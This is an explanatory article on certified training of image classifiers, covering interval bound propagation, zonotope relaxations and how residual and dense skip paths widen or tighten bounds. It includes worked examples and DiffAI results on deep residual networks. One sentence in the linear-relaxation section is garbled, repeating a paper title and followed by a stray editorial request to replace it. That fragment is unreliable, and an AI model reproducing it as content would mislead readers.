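# Residual connections and depth in certified robustness: whether skip paths make provable training easier or harder

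## Proofs of robustness, certified training and paths through a network

Certified training trains a neural network so that a computer can later prove how the network behaves under small changes to its input. The network is usually an image classifier, which may label a photograph correctly but mislabel a copy whose pixels differ too slightly for a person to notice. Such a copy is called an adversarial example. A certificate for an image is a proof that no adversarial example exists within a stated distance of it.

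Skip connections, which come from a different part of the field, carry a signal around a group of layers and combine it with that group's output. They are a large part of the reason ordinary networks with dozens of layers train well. They may not help when the aim is a proof, because a worst-case bound passes through the same layers and skip connections as the signal but is calculated by different rules.

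### Attacks, radii and proofs

The stated distance is the radius, written ε, and its meaning depends on the norm used to measure it. Under the l-infinity norm, each pixel value may change by up to ε. Under the l2 norm, the whole change, treated as one vector, may have a Euclidean length of up to ε. A common l-infinity radius for tests on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, is 8/255. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, this radius lets each colour value change by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

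A classifier computes one score per class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest score. A proof of robustness at an image shows that the true class keeps the highest score at every point within the radius. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which such a proof succeeds. Many papers instead report the complement, verified error. A verified error of 65% is a certified accuracy of 35%.

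A failed search for adversarial examples does not prove that none exist. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues illustrate this in *Scalable Verified Training for Provably Robust Image Classification* with a handwritten eight and a perturbation radius of 0.1. They ran projected gradient descent, a standard attack that follows the slope of the loss to increase it, for 200 steps with ten random restarts. The network still classified the image as an eight under the worst change that the attack found. An exhaustive solver then found another change within the same radius that made the network classify the image as a two.

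The exhaustive solver is impractical for large networks because of the ReLU, the unit that passes positive values unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If we knew whether each ReLU's input was positive or negative, the network would reduce to a linear function and the proof would be easy. But with n ReLUs, a naive solver may have to split the problem into 2^n cases. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. Their solver postponed most of the splits and could prove several properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. By comparison, the largest network that Gowal and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had about 230,000 hidden units.

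Solvers have improved a good deal since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark of two residual networks, each with eight blocks, that allows a tool 100 seconds per image. They still call verification an open problem. The benchmark leaves out images that a quick bound can settle, so the remaining images are hard cases. Even 100 seconds per image is far too long for training. A run of 160 passes over CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images needs a worst-case loss eight million times, which would take about 25 years at 100 seconds each, one after another.

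Training therefore relies on incomplete methods, which compute a guaranteed overestimate of the worst case. If the network still classifies an image correctly under that overestimate, it is provably robust on that image. Otherwise the result is inconclusive, because the network may be vulnerable there or the overestimate may just be too loose.

### Three kinds of bound

Interval bound propagation (IBP) requires the least computation of these methods. It computes a lower and an upper bound for every neuron, working forward one layer at a time. If the inputs to a layer Wx + b lie in a box with centre x and half-width r in each coordinate, the output box has centre Wx + b and half-width |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. At a ReLU, IBP applies the function to both ends of the interval. For a neuron with weights 2 and −1, no bias, and two inputs that each lie between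 0.1 and 0.3, the centre is 0.2 and the half-width is 0.3. Its interval runs from −0.1 to 0.5 before the ReLU and from 0 to 0.5 after it. According to Gowal and colleagues, the whole procedure takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network.

The interval for that single neuron is exact if the two inputs can vary independently. The bounds become loose at the next layer because IBP treats all the incoming intervals as independent, when they may come from the same pixels. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with a tiny network, where proving robustness requires showing that the wrong class's score minus the right one's stays below zero. The true maximum of this difference is −0.3, so the network is robust, but IBP gives an upper bound of 0.6 and so cannot prove it.

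They also locate the loss exactly for purely linear layers. For two layers with weights W₁ and W₂ and an input radius ε, the smallest correct output box has half-width |W₂W₁| times ε, whereas IBP computes |W₂||W₁| times ε. The IBP box can be wider because IBP takes absolute values before multiplying the matrices, which prevents positive and negative contributions from cancelling. The tightness of the bound is the ratio of the smallest correct width to the IBP width. It equals 1 when IBP is exact and approaches 0 as the intervals become useless.

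Linear relaxation keeps some of the dependence that IBP throws away. The difference shows at an unstable ReLU, one whose input interval straddles zero. IBP allows any output from zero up to the upper bound, whatever the input was. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, a 2026 paper, contrasts *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026)

 

(The last sentence above came out garbled. Please replace it with the one that opens the next paragraph.)

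*Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) contrasts this box with the tighter convex hull, a triangle whose upper edge is a sloping line. The neuron above, with an input interval from −0.1 to 0.5, outputs 0 when its input is 0. At that input, the line caps the output at about 0.08, while the box allows up to 0.5. Because the triangle's limits are linear functions of earlier values, a verifier can trace them back towards the input, and opposite contributions can cancel. *Position* (2025) describes IBP as the more general method but notes that relaxation typically gives tighter bounds.

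A Lipschitz bound can certify a prediction without tracking individual neurons. A network has l2-Lipschitz constant K if moving the input by a distance d never moves the vector of scores by more than K times d. Let m be the margin, the gap between the top two scores. The gap between any two scores changes by at most √2 times the distance the score vector moves, so no input change shorter than m/(√2·K) can alter the prediction. With K = 1 and a margin of 0.5, the proven l2 radius is about 0.35. For a plain network with ReLUs, K is at most the product of the layers' constants. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) describes this product as quick to compute but typically loose.

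### Training on a bound

Adversarial training attacks the network at each step and trains on the worst inputs that the attack finds. Since an attack can miss the worst input, the loss it minimises is a lower bound on the true worst-case loss. Certified training instead minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

To train with IBP, Gowal and colleagues take the lower bound of the true class's score and the upper bounds of all the others, and feed these into cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. No permitted input can produce a higher loss than this certified loss. Training starts with the ordinary loss alone and moves to an equal mix of the two. The gradient passes through the bound computation, so the weights can adapt until the bound, which is weak on arbitrary networks, becomes tight on this one.

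That adaptation complicates comparisons, because a network trained on one bound may be provably robust only when checked with that bound. Gowal and colleagues therefore measured verified error with an exact solver, allowed it ten minutes per image, and counted undecided images as failures. Certified accuracy depends on the verifier used for evaluation as well as on the network.

*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports that training at the full radius from the first step easily diverges or gets stuck at a degenerate solution. The remedy is warm-up, which gradually increases the radius from zero to its target. One earlier method used 900 of its 2,000 epochs (passes over the training data) for warm-up.

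Shi and colleagues traced part of the trouble to the starting weights. At initialisation, a layer with n inputs per neuron multiplies the expected interval width by n/2 times the average absolute weight. Under a popular initialisation scheme, this factor is √n/4, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. They chose smaller starting weights that bring the factor to 1, normalised every layer, and penalised loose bounds during warm-up. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they reached a certified accuracy of 34.97% in 160 epochs. Later methods often combine IBP with attacks, but the leading ones are still built on interval bounds.

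### Blocks, branches and paths

A residual block outputs x + g(x), where the skip path carries the input x unchanged and the branch g usually contains a few weight layers. Kaiming He and three co-authors introduced residual networks in 2016 to make very deep networks easier to optimise. In a plain network, the gradient that reaches the first layer is a product with one factor per layer, so twenty factors of 0.5 would shrink it to less than a millionth of its original size. In a residual block with a single number as input, the factor is 1 + g′(x), which stays close to 1 even when the branch's contribution g′(x) is close to 0.

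A dense block concatenates features, whereas a residual block adds them. Each layer in a dense block receives the block's input and the outputs of all earlier layers in the block.

Both designs contain multiple paths from input to output. In a residual network with three blocks, a signal can take the skip path or the branch at each block, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. One path crosses no branch, three cross one, three cross two, and one crosses all three. A path's length is the number of weight layers it crosses. If each branch has two weight layers, and the network has one more before the blocks and one after, the shortest path has length two and the longest has length eight. A plain network with the same eight layers has a single path of length eight.

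These eight paths are not separate networks whose outputs add up to the full network's output. The second branch receives x + g₁(x), and a branch with ReLUs does not in general map a sum to the sum of its outputs on the two parts. The Lipschitz bound, however, does have one term per path. Luo and colleagues prove that K is at most the sum, over all paths, of the product of the constants along each path. For three blocks whose branches all have constant c, this sum is 1 + 3c + 3c² + c³, ignoring the outer layers.

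### Looseness and ease of optimisation

The question of whether skip paths make provable training easier or harder has two parts. The first is looseness, or how far the computed bound lies above the true worst case when the weights are fixed. The second is optimisation, or how low training from random weights can push that bound while the network still classifies well.

A skip connection may loosen an interval bound, because IBP adds the widths of x and g(x) as if the two were unrelated, but it may still help gradients pass through the network. The case for skip connections in ordinary training doesn't automatically apply to certified training. They were used there to keep gradients from shrinking with depth, whereas Shi and colleagues found that interval widths grow rapidly as networks get deeper.

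Mao and colleagues report that training with IBP, the least precise of the common bounds, consistently beat training with tighter ones. They cite earlier theoretical work that attributes this to the harder optimisation problems that precise bounds create. However, Shi and colleagues observed that IBP training favours ReLUs stuck at zero, because these dead neurons have very tight intervals, and that too many of them harm classification.

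Low certified accuracy may result from a loose bound, failed optimisation or both, so certified accuracy alone cannot separate the two effects. Under the small-network-first hypothesis, a conjecture from 2019, a network with short paths first learns a small provable network and then brings in its branches. This hypothesis concerns optimisation, so it could hold even if every skip connection made the bound looser.

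## What one skip connection does to a bound: a worked example

A residual block with a single input is small enough to bound by hand, and it already shows how a skip connection loosens an interval bound. Let the input x lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and let the branch be

g(x) = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x).

When x is positive, the second term is zero and the branch outputs −0.5x. When x is negative, the first term is zero and the second is 0.5(−x), which is also −0.5x. The block therefore outputs x + g(x) = 0.5x for every input. Its true output runs from −0.5 to 0.5, a half-width of 0.5.

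### One block under two bounds

IBP first bounds the branch. Its two hidden neurons receive x and −x, which both lie in [−1, 1]. The ReLUs map each interval to [0, 1], with centre 0.5 and half-width 0.5. The output weights are −0.5 and 0.5, so the weighted centres cancel and the weighted half-widths add up to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. IBP therefore bounds the branch's output by [−0.5, 0.5], which is exactly its true range.

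The skip path carries x with its interval [−1, 1]. IBP sums the two paths by adding their lower bounds together and their upper bounds together, which gives [−1.5, 1.5]. The half-width is 1.5, three times the true value, so the tightness is one third.

All of the looseness arises at the addition. An output of 1.5 would need x = 1 and g(x) = 0.5 at once, but the branch outputs 0.5 only when x = −1. Adding the two intervals ignores this link. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* (2026) calls this the dependency problem, and it is not specific to neural networks. In *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) add the expressions 1 + x + 2y and 1 − x − 2y + z, with all three variables between −1 and 1. Interval arithmetic bounds the sum by [−5, 9], but x and y cancel, leaving 2 + z, which lies in [1,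 3].

A zonotope is a linear relaxation that tracks such links. It represents each quantity as a centre plus multiples of error terms, each ranging from −1 to 1. Quantities that depend on the same source share an error term. In the example, x is the error term e.

The ReLU needs an approximation because it is not linear. Liu, Tomioka and Cevher (2019), in *On Certifying Non-uniform Bounds against Adversarial Attacks*, enclose an unstable ReLU with input interval [l, u] between two parallel lines of slope u/(u − l). The lower line passes through zero and the upper one lies −ul/(u − l) above it. For the interval [−1, 1], the slope and the gap are both 0.5. The output is therefore half the input plus something between 0 and 0.5, which the zonotope writes as 0.25 plus 0.25 times a new error term. For suitable values of the new terms e₁ and e₂:

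- ReLU(x) = 0.5e + 0.25 + 0.25e₁
- ReLU(−x) = −0.5e + 0.25 + 0.25e₂
- g(x) = −0.5e − 0.125e₁ + 0.125e₂
- x + g(x) = 0.5e − 0.125e₁ + 0.125e₂

The half-width is the sum of the absolute coefficients, 0.5 + 0.125 + 0.125 = 0.75. The skip path contributes 1 to the coefficient of e and the branch contributes −0.5, so they partly cancel, as they do in the real block. The remaining excess of 0.25 comes from the two ReLUs. Both deviate from their sloping lines by exactly |x|/2, and these deviations would also cancel if the zonotope used one error term for both, but it gives each ReLU a separate one.

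On the branch alone, the zonotope is looser than IBP, with a half-width of 0.75 against 0.5. It becomes tighter only when the skip path is added. Its advantage grows if the ReLUs are stable. Suppose x lies between 0.2 and 1, so that one ReLU is always on and the other always off. The true output then runs from 0.1 to 0.5, and the zonotope finds this range exactly. IBP computes [−0.3, 0.9], which still has three times the true half-width. If the certificate required a positive output, IBP would fail to prove it, even though the true output is never below 0.1.

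Flipping the sign of the branch reverses the ranking. With g(x) = +0.5x, the block outputs 1.5x and the true half-width on [−1, 1] is 1.5. IBP adds 1 and 0.5 as before and gets 1.5, which is now exact. The zonotope gives 1.5 from the shared term plus 0.25 from the ReLUs, or 1.75.

This agrees with a condition that Mao and colleagues proved for two-layer linear networks. IBP is exact if and only if, for each input and each output, the contributions through all the hidden neurons have the same sign. The skip path acts as one more hidden neuron with a contribution of +1, so the condition holds when the branch reinforces the input but not when it corrects it.

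Liu and colleagues also found that either method can give the tighter bound, using two toy networks without skip connections. On a network with a single hidden ReLU, IBP was exact and the relaxation was loose. On a network whose two hidden ReLUs always receive opposite inputs, the relaxation was exact and IBP's interval was twice as wide as the true range. They therefore compute both bounds at every layer and keep the tighter lower bound and the tighter upper bound. On the residual block and its flipped version, this gives 0.75 and 1.5.

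### Ten blocks

Each block halves the true range, but IBP multiplies its half-width by 1.5. The zonotope halves every existing coefficient and then adds new error terms totaling a quarter of the incoming half-width, so each block multiplies its half-width by 0.75. After ten stacked copies of the block, the IBP bound is about 59,000 times as wide as the true range, and the zonotope bound is about 58 times as wide.

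| Branch | Blocks | True half-width | IBP | Zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5x | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| −0.5x | 10 | 0.00098 | 57.7 | 0.056 |
| +0.5x | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| +0.5x | 10 | 57.7 | 57.7 | 269 |

With the correcting branch, IBP overestimates the final half-width by a factor of 3¹⁰, or 59,049. The zonotope overestimates it by a factor of about 58, but its bound shrinks with depth, as the true range does. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) describes the same compounding in networks generally, where each layer starts from bounds that are already too wide and widens them further. Mirman, Singh and Vechev (2020), in *A Provable Defense for Deep Residual Networks*, warn that on an 18-layer residual network the intervals may overflow before the calculation reaches the loss, which makes optimising that loss futile.

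These figures hold for fixed weights, but the bound also affects which weights training finds. Let the branch be cx, where c is trainable. The true half-width of the block is |1 + c|, whereas IBP computes 1 + |c|. Moving c from 0 to −0.5 halves the true range and makes the function more robust, yet it raises the IBP half-width from 1 to 1.5. A training step that lowers the IBP half-width therefore moves c towards zero, whatever its sign. Such training keeps c away from zero only if the branch improves classification enough to outweigh the added width. If the designer knew that the branch was linear, they could merge the two paths into the single weight 1 + c before applying IBP, which would then compute the true half-width.

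### Which paths supply the width

The calculation extends to blocks with many neurons. Suppose every input to a block has half-width r and the branch is a matrix G. IBP gives each branch output a half-width of r times the sum of the absolute values in the corresponding row of G. If all these row sums equal a, adding the skip path gives the block an output half-width of (1 + a)r. If the branch has several layers, a comes from the product of their absolute matrices, and ReLUs can reduce it. In the scalar example, the two layers alone would give a = 1, and the ReLUs reduce this to 0.5.

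After L identical blocks, the half-width is (1 + a)ᴸ times the original. The binomial theorem splits this factor according to path length:

(1 + a)ᴸ = Σⱼ C(L, j)·aʲ, for j from 0 to L.

There are C(L, j) ways to choose j blocks out of L, so C(L, j) paths take the branch in exactly j blocks and the skip path in the rest. Each contributes aʲ. The Lipschitz bound on a residual stack expands in the same way.

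With a = 0.2 and L = 10, the factor is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, and the 1,024 paths contribute as follows.

| Branches crossed | Number of paths | Contribution of each | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 16% |
| 1 | 10 | 0.2 | 2 | 32% |
| 2 | 45 | 0.04 | 1.8 | 29% |
| 3 | 120 | 0.008 | 0.96 | 16% |
| 4 | 210 | 0.0016 | 0.34 | 5% |
| 5 to 10 | 638 | 0.00032 or less | 0.10 | 2% |

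The 176 paths that cross three branches or fewer contribute 93% of the width. The 638 paths that cross at least five make up more than half of all paths but contribute less than 2%. For the interval bound, this ten-block network therefore behaves much like a network two or three blocks deep.

That conclusion depends on small branches. Weighted by width, the average path crosses L·a/(1 + a) branches, which is about 1.7 in the table. A 3×3 convolution over 64 channels has 576 inputs per neuron. Under the popular initialisation that Shi and colleagues analysed, it multiplies the width by √576/4 = 6, so a branch of two such layers has a = 36. The average path then crosses 9.7 of the ten branches, and the longest path accounts for 76% of the total growth in width, a factor of about 5 × 10¹⁵. A residual network's bound therefore behaves like that of a shallow network only if the starting weights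 or the training make the branches small.

### What the identity does to width and gradient

In a plain chain where every layer multiplies the width by a factor b, L layers multiply it by bᴸ. Fifty layers with b = 0.9 shrink the width to 0.5% of its original size, while fifty layers with b = 1.1 enlarge it 117 times. Ten of the branches in the table, placed one after another without skip paths, would shrink the width to a ten-millionth of its original size.

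IBP bounds on plain chains can also grow exponentially with depth when the true range hardly changes. Krukowski and colleagues studied chains of random orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without stretching it. They proved that IBP multiplies the half-width by about √(2n/π) at each layer of n neurons, while the half-width of the smallest correct box for the whole chain stays at about √(2n/π) times the input's, however many layers there are. With 100 neurons per layer, √(2n/π) is about 8. After ten layers, the IBP half-width is about a billion times the input's, while that of the smallest correct box is about 8 times the input's.

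With an identity path, the IBP half-width can't shrink from one block to the next, because the factor 1 + a is never below 1. This holds even if the block contracts its input, as the scalar example does. The ratio of interval width to signal matters more than absolute width, because a later layer can scale the class scores and their intervals down together. Each correcting block halves the signal and widens the interval by half, so the ratio triples. A reinforcing block multiplies both by 1.5, so the ratio stays the same.

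The same factor appears in the gradient. If block i multiplies the width by 1 + aᵢ, an input radius of ε produces a final half-width of (1 + a₁)(1 + a₂)…(1 + a_L)·ε. The derivative with respect to a₁ is (1 + a₂)…(1 + a_L)·ε, which is at least ε, so the first block always receives a usable signal about how its weights affect the final bound. With ten blocks and every aᵢ = 0.2, the derivative is about 5.2ε. In the plain chain of the same ten branches, it is 0.2⁹·ε, about half a millionth of ε, and the first layer would learn almost nothing from the bound.

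The 1 that the skip path contributes loosens the bound by adding width that may not exist in the true output, but it also makes the bound easier to train on by keeping the derivative from vanishing. It does not keep the derivative from exploding. With a = 36, the derivative is 37⁹·ε, more than 10¹⁴ times ε, and gradient steps of that size are useless. Residual networks therefore still need small starting weights and warm-up.

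The guarantee also fails wherever the skip path is not the identity. Image networks reduce the resolution and increase the number of channels at a few points, where x and g(x) have different shapes and can't be added. A common remedy is to put a 1×1 convolution S on the skip path, which is a linear layer that mixes the channels at each pixel. If the absolute row sums of S equal s, the block multiplies the width by s + a instead of 1 + a. With 64 input channels and an average absolute weight of 0.1, s is 6.4. Along the shortest path, which skips every branch, three such shortcuts multiply the width by 262. With an average absolute weight of 0.01, s is 0.64, and they shrink it to about a quarter. The width and gradient can therefore vanish or explode along this path, as in a plain chain.

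Many designs also apply a ReLU after the addition. It replaces negative values with zero, which narrows [−1.5, 1.5] to [0, 1.5]. If the whole interval is negative, its width and gradient both become zero.

The final layer has no skip path around it, so its weights multiply the contribution of every path. It can also loosen the bound. Suppose its inputs are two features, each with half-width 1, and the true class has weights (1, 1) while a wrong class has weights (1, −1). IBP gives each score a half-width of 2, so subtracting one interval from the other gives a half-width of 4. Subtracting the true class's weights from the wrong class's first gives (0, −2), so the difference between the scores has a half-width of only 2.

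Mirman and colleagues avoid this loss with a hybrid zonotope. For each neuron, it stores a centre, coefficients for shared error terms and one private error. With private errors alone, it is the same as IBP. Just before the last linear layer, they convert every private error into a shared term, so contributions to the score difference can cancel. The conversion leaves the set of possible values unchanged, so it can't recover links that earlier blocks discarded. A half-width of 57.7 after ten blocks would stay at 57.7.

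### Dense connectivity

Joining features, as a dense block does, is harmless to an interval bound. If x has the interval [−1, 1] and g(x) has [−0.5, 0.5], the joined vector (x, g(x)) has those same two intervals, one per coordinate. The width grows only at the next layer, which multiplies the half-width of every earlier feature by an absolute weight and adds up the results. For layer i in such a block, the formula is

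rᵢ = Σⱼ |Wⱼᵢ|·r̂ⱼ, over all earlier layers j,

where Wⱼᵢ is the matrix of weights from layer j to layer i, and r̂ⱼ is the half-width of layer j after its ReLU.

A small dense block can be compared with the residual stack. It has an input of half-width 1, ten layers of one neuron each, an absolute weight of 0.2 on every connection, and no ReLUs. The first layer has half-width 0.2, the second 0.2 × 1.2 = 0.24, the third 0.288, and the tenth about 1.03. If a further neuron adds up the input and all ten features with weight 1, its half-width is 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, the same as in the residual stack. The binomial table also applies, because the dense block has the same C(10, j) paths that cross exactly j of the ten layers.

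A residual block adds the width of its branch's bounds to the skip path's coordinates, and every later block receives the sum. In a dense block, a feature with wide bounds keeps its own coordinates, so a later layer can give it a weight near zero and still use the features with narrow bounds. Training with dense blocks can therefore bypass a poorly bounded layer without switching it off for the whole network.

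However, each layer in a dense block takes more features as input than the one before, so the sum in the formula rises steadily along the block if the average absolute weight stays the same. The dependency problem also remains. A layer that takes x and −0.5x as inputs with weights of 1 has an IBP half-width of 1.5, the same as if a residual block had added them.

### Arbitrary forward connections and linear relaxations

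Residual and dense networks are both special cases of a network in which any layer may feed any later layer. Liu and colleagues write such a network as

zᵢ = Σⱼ Wⱼᵢ·σ(zⱼ) + bᵢ, over all earlier layers j,

where σ is the activation function and Wⱼᵢ is zero when there is no connection. A plain network keeps only the matrices between neighbouring layers, while a skip path corresponds to an identity matrix between layers further apart. For IBP, the width formula of the dense block holds without change.

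If the activation functions are left out, the width has a closed form. For each path p from input to output, let Wₚ be the product of the weight matrices along it in order, and let Aₚ be the product of their absolute values. For an input radius of ε,

- IBP half-width = (Σₚ Aₚ)·ε
- smallest correct half-width = |Σₚ Wₚ|·ε.

With a single path, these reduce to the two expressions Mao and colleagues derived for plain linear networks, and IBP loses only the cancellation inside the matrix products. With more than one path, IBP also loses the cancellation between paths, because it ignores their signs when it adds them. In the scalar block, the two paths contribute 1 and −0.5, so IBP computes 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while the correct value is |1 − 0.5| = 0.5.

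A linear relaxation stays close to the correct calculation. Liu and colleagues replace each ReLU with its sloping line, multiply the weights and slopes along each path, and sum the signed products over all paths before taking any absolute values. The number of paths may be exponential in the depth, but a layer-by-layer recursion computes the sum without listing them.

The relaxation still takes much more computation than IBP. For a plain network with N layers of up to n neurons, Liu and colleagues estimate that the relaxation takes on the order of N²n³ operations and IBP takes Nn². With ten layers of 1,000 neurons, the relaxation takes about ten thousand times as many operations.

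*CNN-Cert* (Boopathy, Weng and colleagues, 2018) bounds a residual block's output between two linear functions of its input. The coefficient of each function is the branch's linear coefficient plus the identity matrix I, which accounts for the skip path. In the scalar example, the branch's coefficient is −0.5 and adding 1 gives 0.5, so the block's output lies between 0.5x − 0.25 and 0.5x + 0.25. The constant terms come entirely from the two ReLUs.

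In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) reach the same bound by starting from the output in question and passing coefficients backwards through a second network. This dual network has the same skip connections, running in the opposite direction.

To find the smallest output of the scalar block, the calculation starts with a coefficient of −1. The skip path carries −1 back to the input and the branch adds 0.5, which leaves −0.5. Since x can be as large as 1, this term contributes −0.5 to the bound. The relaxed ReLUs lower it by a further 0.25, giving −0.75, the same as the zonotope bound. Wong and colleagues prove that linear operations add no looseness in the dual network, and they extend the method to any pattern of skip connections, including dense ones. All the slack in the block comes from the triangle that encloses each unstable ReLU.

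The identity path carries that slack forward unchanged. An error from the first block reaches the output undiminished if the later branches are close to zero, and grows if they reinforce their input, which is how the zonotope reached 269 in the stack of reinforcing blocks. Liu and colleagues note that the ReLU approximation worsens as the input radius grows, so IBP may be tighter at a large radius, especially in networks with few or narrow layers.

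## ResNet-34 and DenseNet-100 trained with interval bounds, 2019

In a 2019 preprint, Mirman and colleagues showed that it is possible to train a deep residual network on interval bounds. Their ResNet-34 has 967,000 neurons, about four times as many as the largest CIFAR-10 network of Gowal and colleagues, and their DenseNet-100 has 4.5 million. But accuracy was low, and none of the six networks in the main experiments reached a certified accuracy above 23.2% on CIFAR-10 at an l-infinity radius of 8/255.

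Mirman, Gehr and Vechev introduced the training system, DiffAI, in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (2018). Abstract interpretation, a technique from program verification, runs a program on a whole set of inputs at once and computes a superset of the possible outputs. DiffAI makes that computation differentiable, so gradient descent can lower the resulting bound. The 2019 version adds three tools for deep networks: layers that change only the analysis, a loss on intermediate layers, and training on sampled sub-boxes.

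### Layers that change only the analysis

DiffAI uses the hybrid zonotope for its bounds. In symbols, a neuron's value is

c + b·β + Σⱼ Eⱼ·eⱼ.

Here c is the centre, β is the private error and the eⱼ are the shared terms, so the half-width is b + Σⱼ |Eⱼ|. A linear layer multiplies the shared coefficients by its signed weights and the private ones by the absolute values of those weights. *PaRoT* (2020), which describes another robust training framework, treats the ordinary zonotope as the special case with no private errors.

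Shared terms take memory. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If each had its own shared term, a layer of 32,768 neurons would need about 100 million coefficients per image, compared with about one million for 32 shared terms.

Mirman and colleagues therefore let the designer decide where the shared terms go. A correlation layer converts the private errors of selected neurons into new shared terms, and a decorrelation layer folds shared terms back into private errors. Neither layer changes what the network computes for an ordinary image.

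A small example shows how much the selection matters. Let x and y each lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes u = x + y and v = x − y, and the next computes w = u + v. Since w = 2x, its true half-width is 2. With private errors only, u and v each get a half-width of 2, and w gets 4. If a correlation layer first gives y a shared term, that term enters u with coefficient +1 and v with −1, so it cancels in w and the half-width is 2. If x gets the shared term instead, the half-width stays at 4 because the private errors from y add up. Even with the shared term on y, a decorrelation layer between the two steps would bring the half-width back to 4.

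In practice, one rule picks the neurons with the largest upper bounds and another picks evenly spaced ones. When a decorrelation layer must drop shared terms, it keeps the ones whose absolute coefficients, summed over all neurons, are largest.

Mirman and colleagues tried two arrangements of layers that add or remove shared terms in ResNet-Tiny, a network with five residual blocks. The sparser arrangement creates 32 shared terms at the input, cuts them to eight after the first layer and four after the first block, drops them all after the second block, and adds ten new ones before the fully connected layers. The denser one also creates new terms after the first layer and after each of the first three blocks. After 350 epochs with the same training recipe, certified accuracy was 17.7% without these layers, 19.6% with the sparser arrangement and 19.2% with the denser one. An epoch took 130,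 220 and 345 seconds respectively.

In a second set of 400-epoch runs with four recipes, the sparser arrangement raised certified accuracy by 1.0 to 1.5 points under three recipes and lowered it by 0.4 points under the fourth, plain IBP. According to the layer listings, the added layers are active only during training, except for the conversion before the last linear layer, which every network uses in both training and testing. Any gain must therefore come from the weights that training finds rather than from a sharper proof at test time.

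### A loss on intermediate layers

Correlation layers slow the growth of the bounds but may not prevent overflow in an 18-layer network. Mirman and colleagues therefore added a loss at an intermediate layer, where the numbers are still finite. An intermediate layer has no true class to favour, so the loss penalises overlap between neurons instead. If two neurons' intervals overlap, the bounds don't determine which has the larger value.

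For a neuron i with interval [lᵢ, uᵢ], the loss has two terms:

- the largest value of uⱼ − lᵢ among neurons j with lⱼ ≤ lᵢ
- the largest value of uᵢ − lⱼ among neurons j with uⱼ ≥ uᵢ.

Negative differences count as zero, and the loss is the average over all the terms. Each neuron is one of its own candidates, so both of its terms are at least as large as its own interval width. The loss is therefore never below the average width, and it is higher when a wide interval covers a narrow one. For example, two neurons with intervals [0, 4] and [1, 1.5] have an average width of 2.25. The first contributes 4 and 4, and the second contributes 3 and 1.5, so the loss is 3.125.

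No reported run uses this loss alone, so it is hard to tell how much it helps. On SkipNet-18, an 18-layer network with few skip connections, Mirman and colleagues applied it for the first 90 epochs together with correlation and decorrelation layers. Compared with a run without the loss or these layers, accuracy rose from 28.5% to 29.5%, but certified accuracy fell from 20.5% to 18.5%. An epoch took 342 seconds instead of 102. The batch size also differed, at 100 images instead of 200.

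### Training on sampled sub-boxes

Ordinary warm-up centres a small box on the training image and enlarges it. The sampling method in DiffAI instead centres a small box on a random point in the allowed region, which extends ε from the image in each coordinate. If the box has a fraction δ of the region's width, its half-width is δε and its centre may lie up to (1 − δ)ε from the image in each coordinate, so the box stays inside the region. At δ = 0.5 and ε = 8/255, the half-width and the maximum offset are both 4/255. As δ rises from 0 to 1, training moves from random points to the full box.

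Sampling is meant to make the last steps of warm-up easier. With ordinary warm-up, just before training reaches the full radius, the network is already robust at a slightly smaller radius around the image itself. With sampling, it should also be robust at that smaller radius around other points in the region.

The total loss mixes this bound with a loss on a single input, and most recipes raise the bound's weight to one half. Some variants compute the single-input loss on an attacked image. Others also enlarge the sampling region gradually, so the network can learn the unperturbed images first.

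Sampling made the largest difference on SkipNet-18. The baseline, ordinary warm-up with IBP, was at 10.2% accuracy, about chance for ten classes, when Mirman and colleagues stopped it after 350 epochs. With sampled sub-boxes, the same network reached 28.5% accuracy and 20.5% certified accuracy. Adding a five-step attack to the single-input loss gave 28.4% and 21.2%.

It is not entirely clear which recipe failed. *DiffAI v3*, the guide to the code released by ETH Zurich's SRI lab, lists a recipe under the SkipNet-18 baseline's name that already samples sub-boxes. According to the guide, its names differ slightly from the paper's, so this may just be a difference in naming.

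*Certified Training* (2022) later introduced SABR, a training method that propagates a small box containing an adversarial example. SABR uses an attack to position the box instead of placing it at random.

### Results on six networks

For each network, Mirman and colleagues report the recipe with the highest certified accuracy. The path lengths below are the number of weight layers in the layer listings, where each 1×1 convolution on a skip path counts as one layer.

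| Network | Neurons | Shortest path | Longest path | Added analysis layers | Accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-Tiny | 312,000 | 8 | 13 | many | 40.2% | 23.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 558,000 | 7 | 20 | none | 32.3% | 22.3% |
| DenseNet-100 | 4.5 million | 4 | 100 | none | 36.4% | 21.9% |
| SkipNet-18 | 558,000 | 17 | 20 | none | 28.4% | 21.2% |
| ResNet-34 | 967,000 | 7 | 36 | none | 35.1% | 19.5% |
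| ResNet-Large | 640,000 | 10 | 17 | many, plus two intermediate losses | 38.1% | 3.0% |

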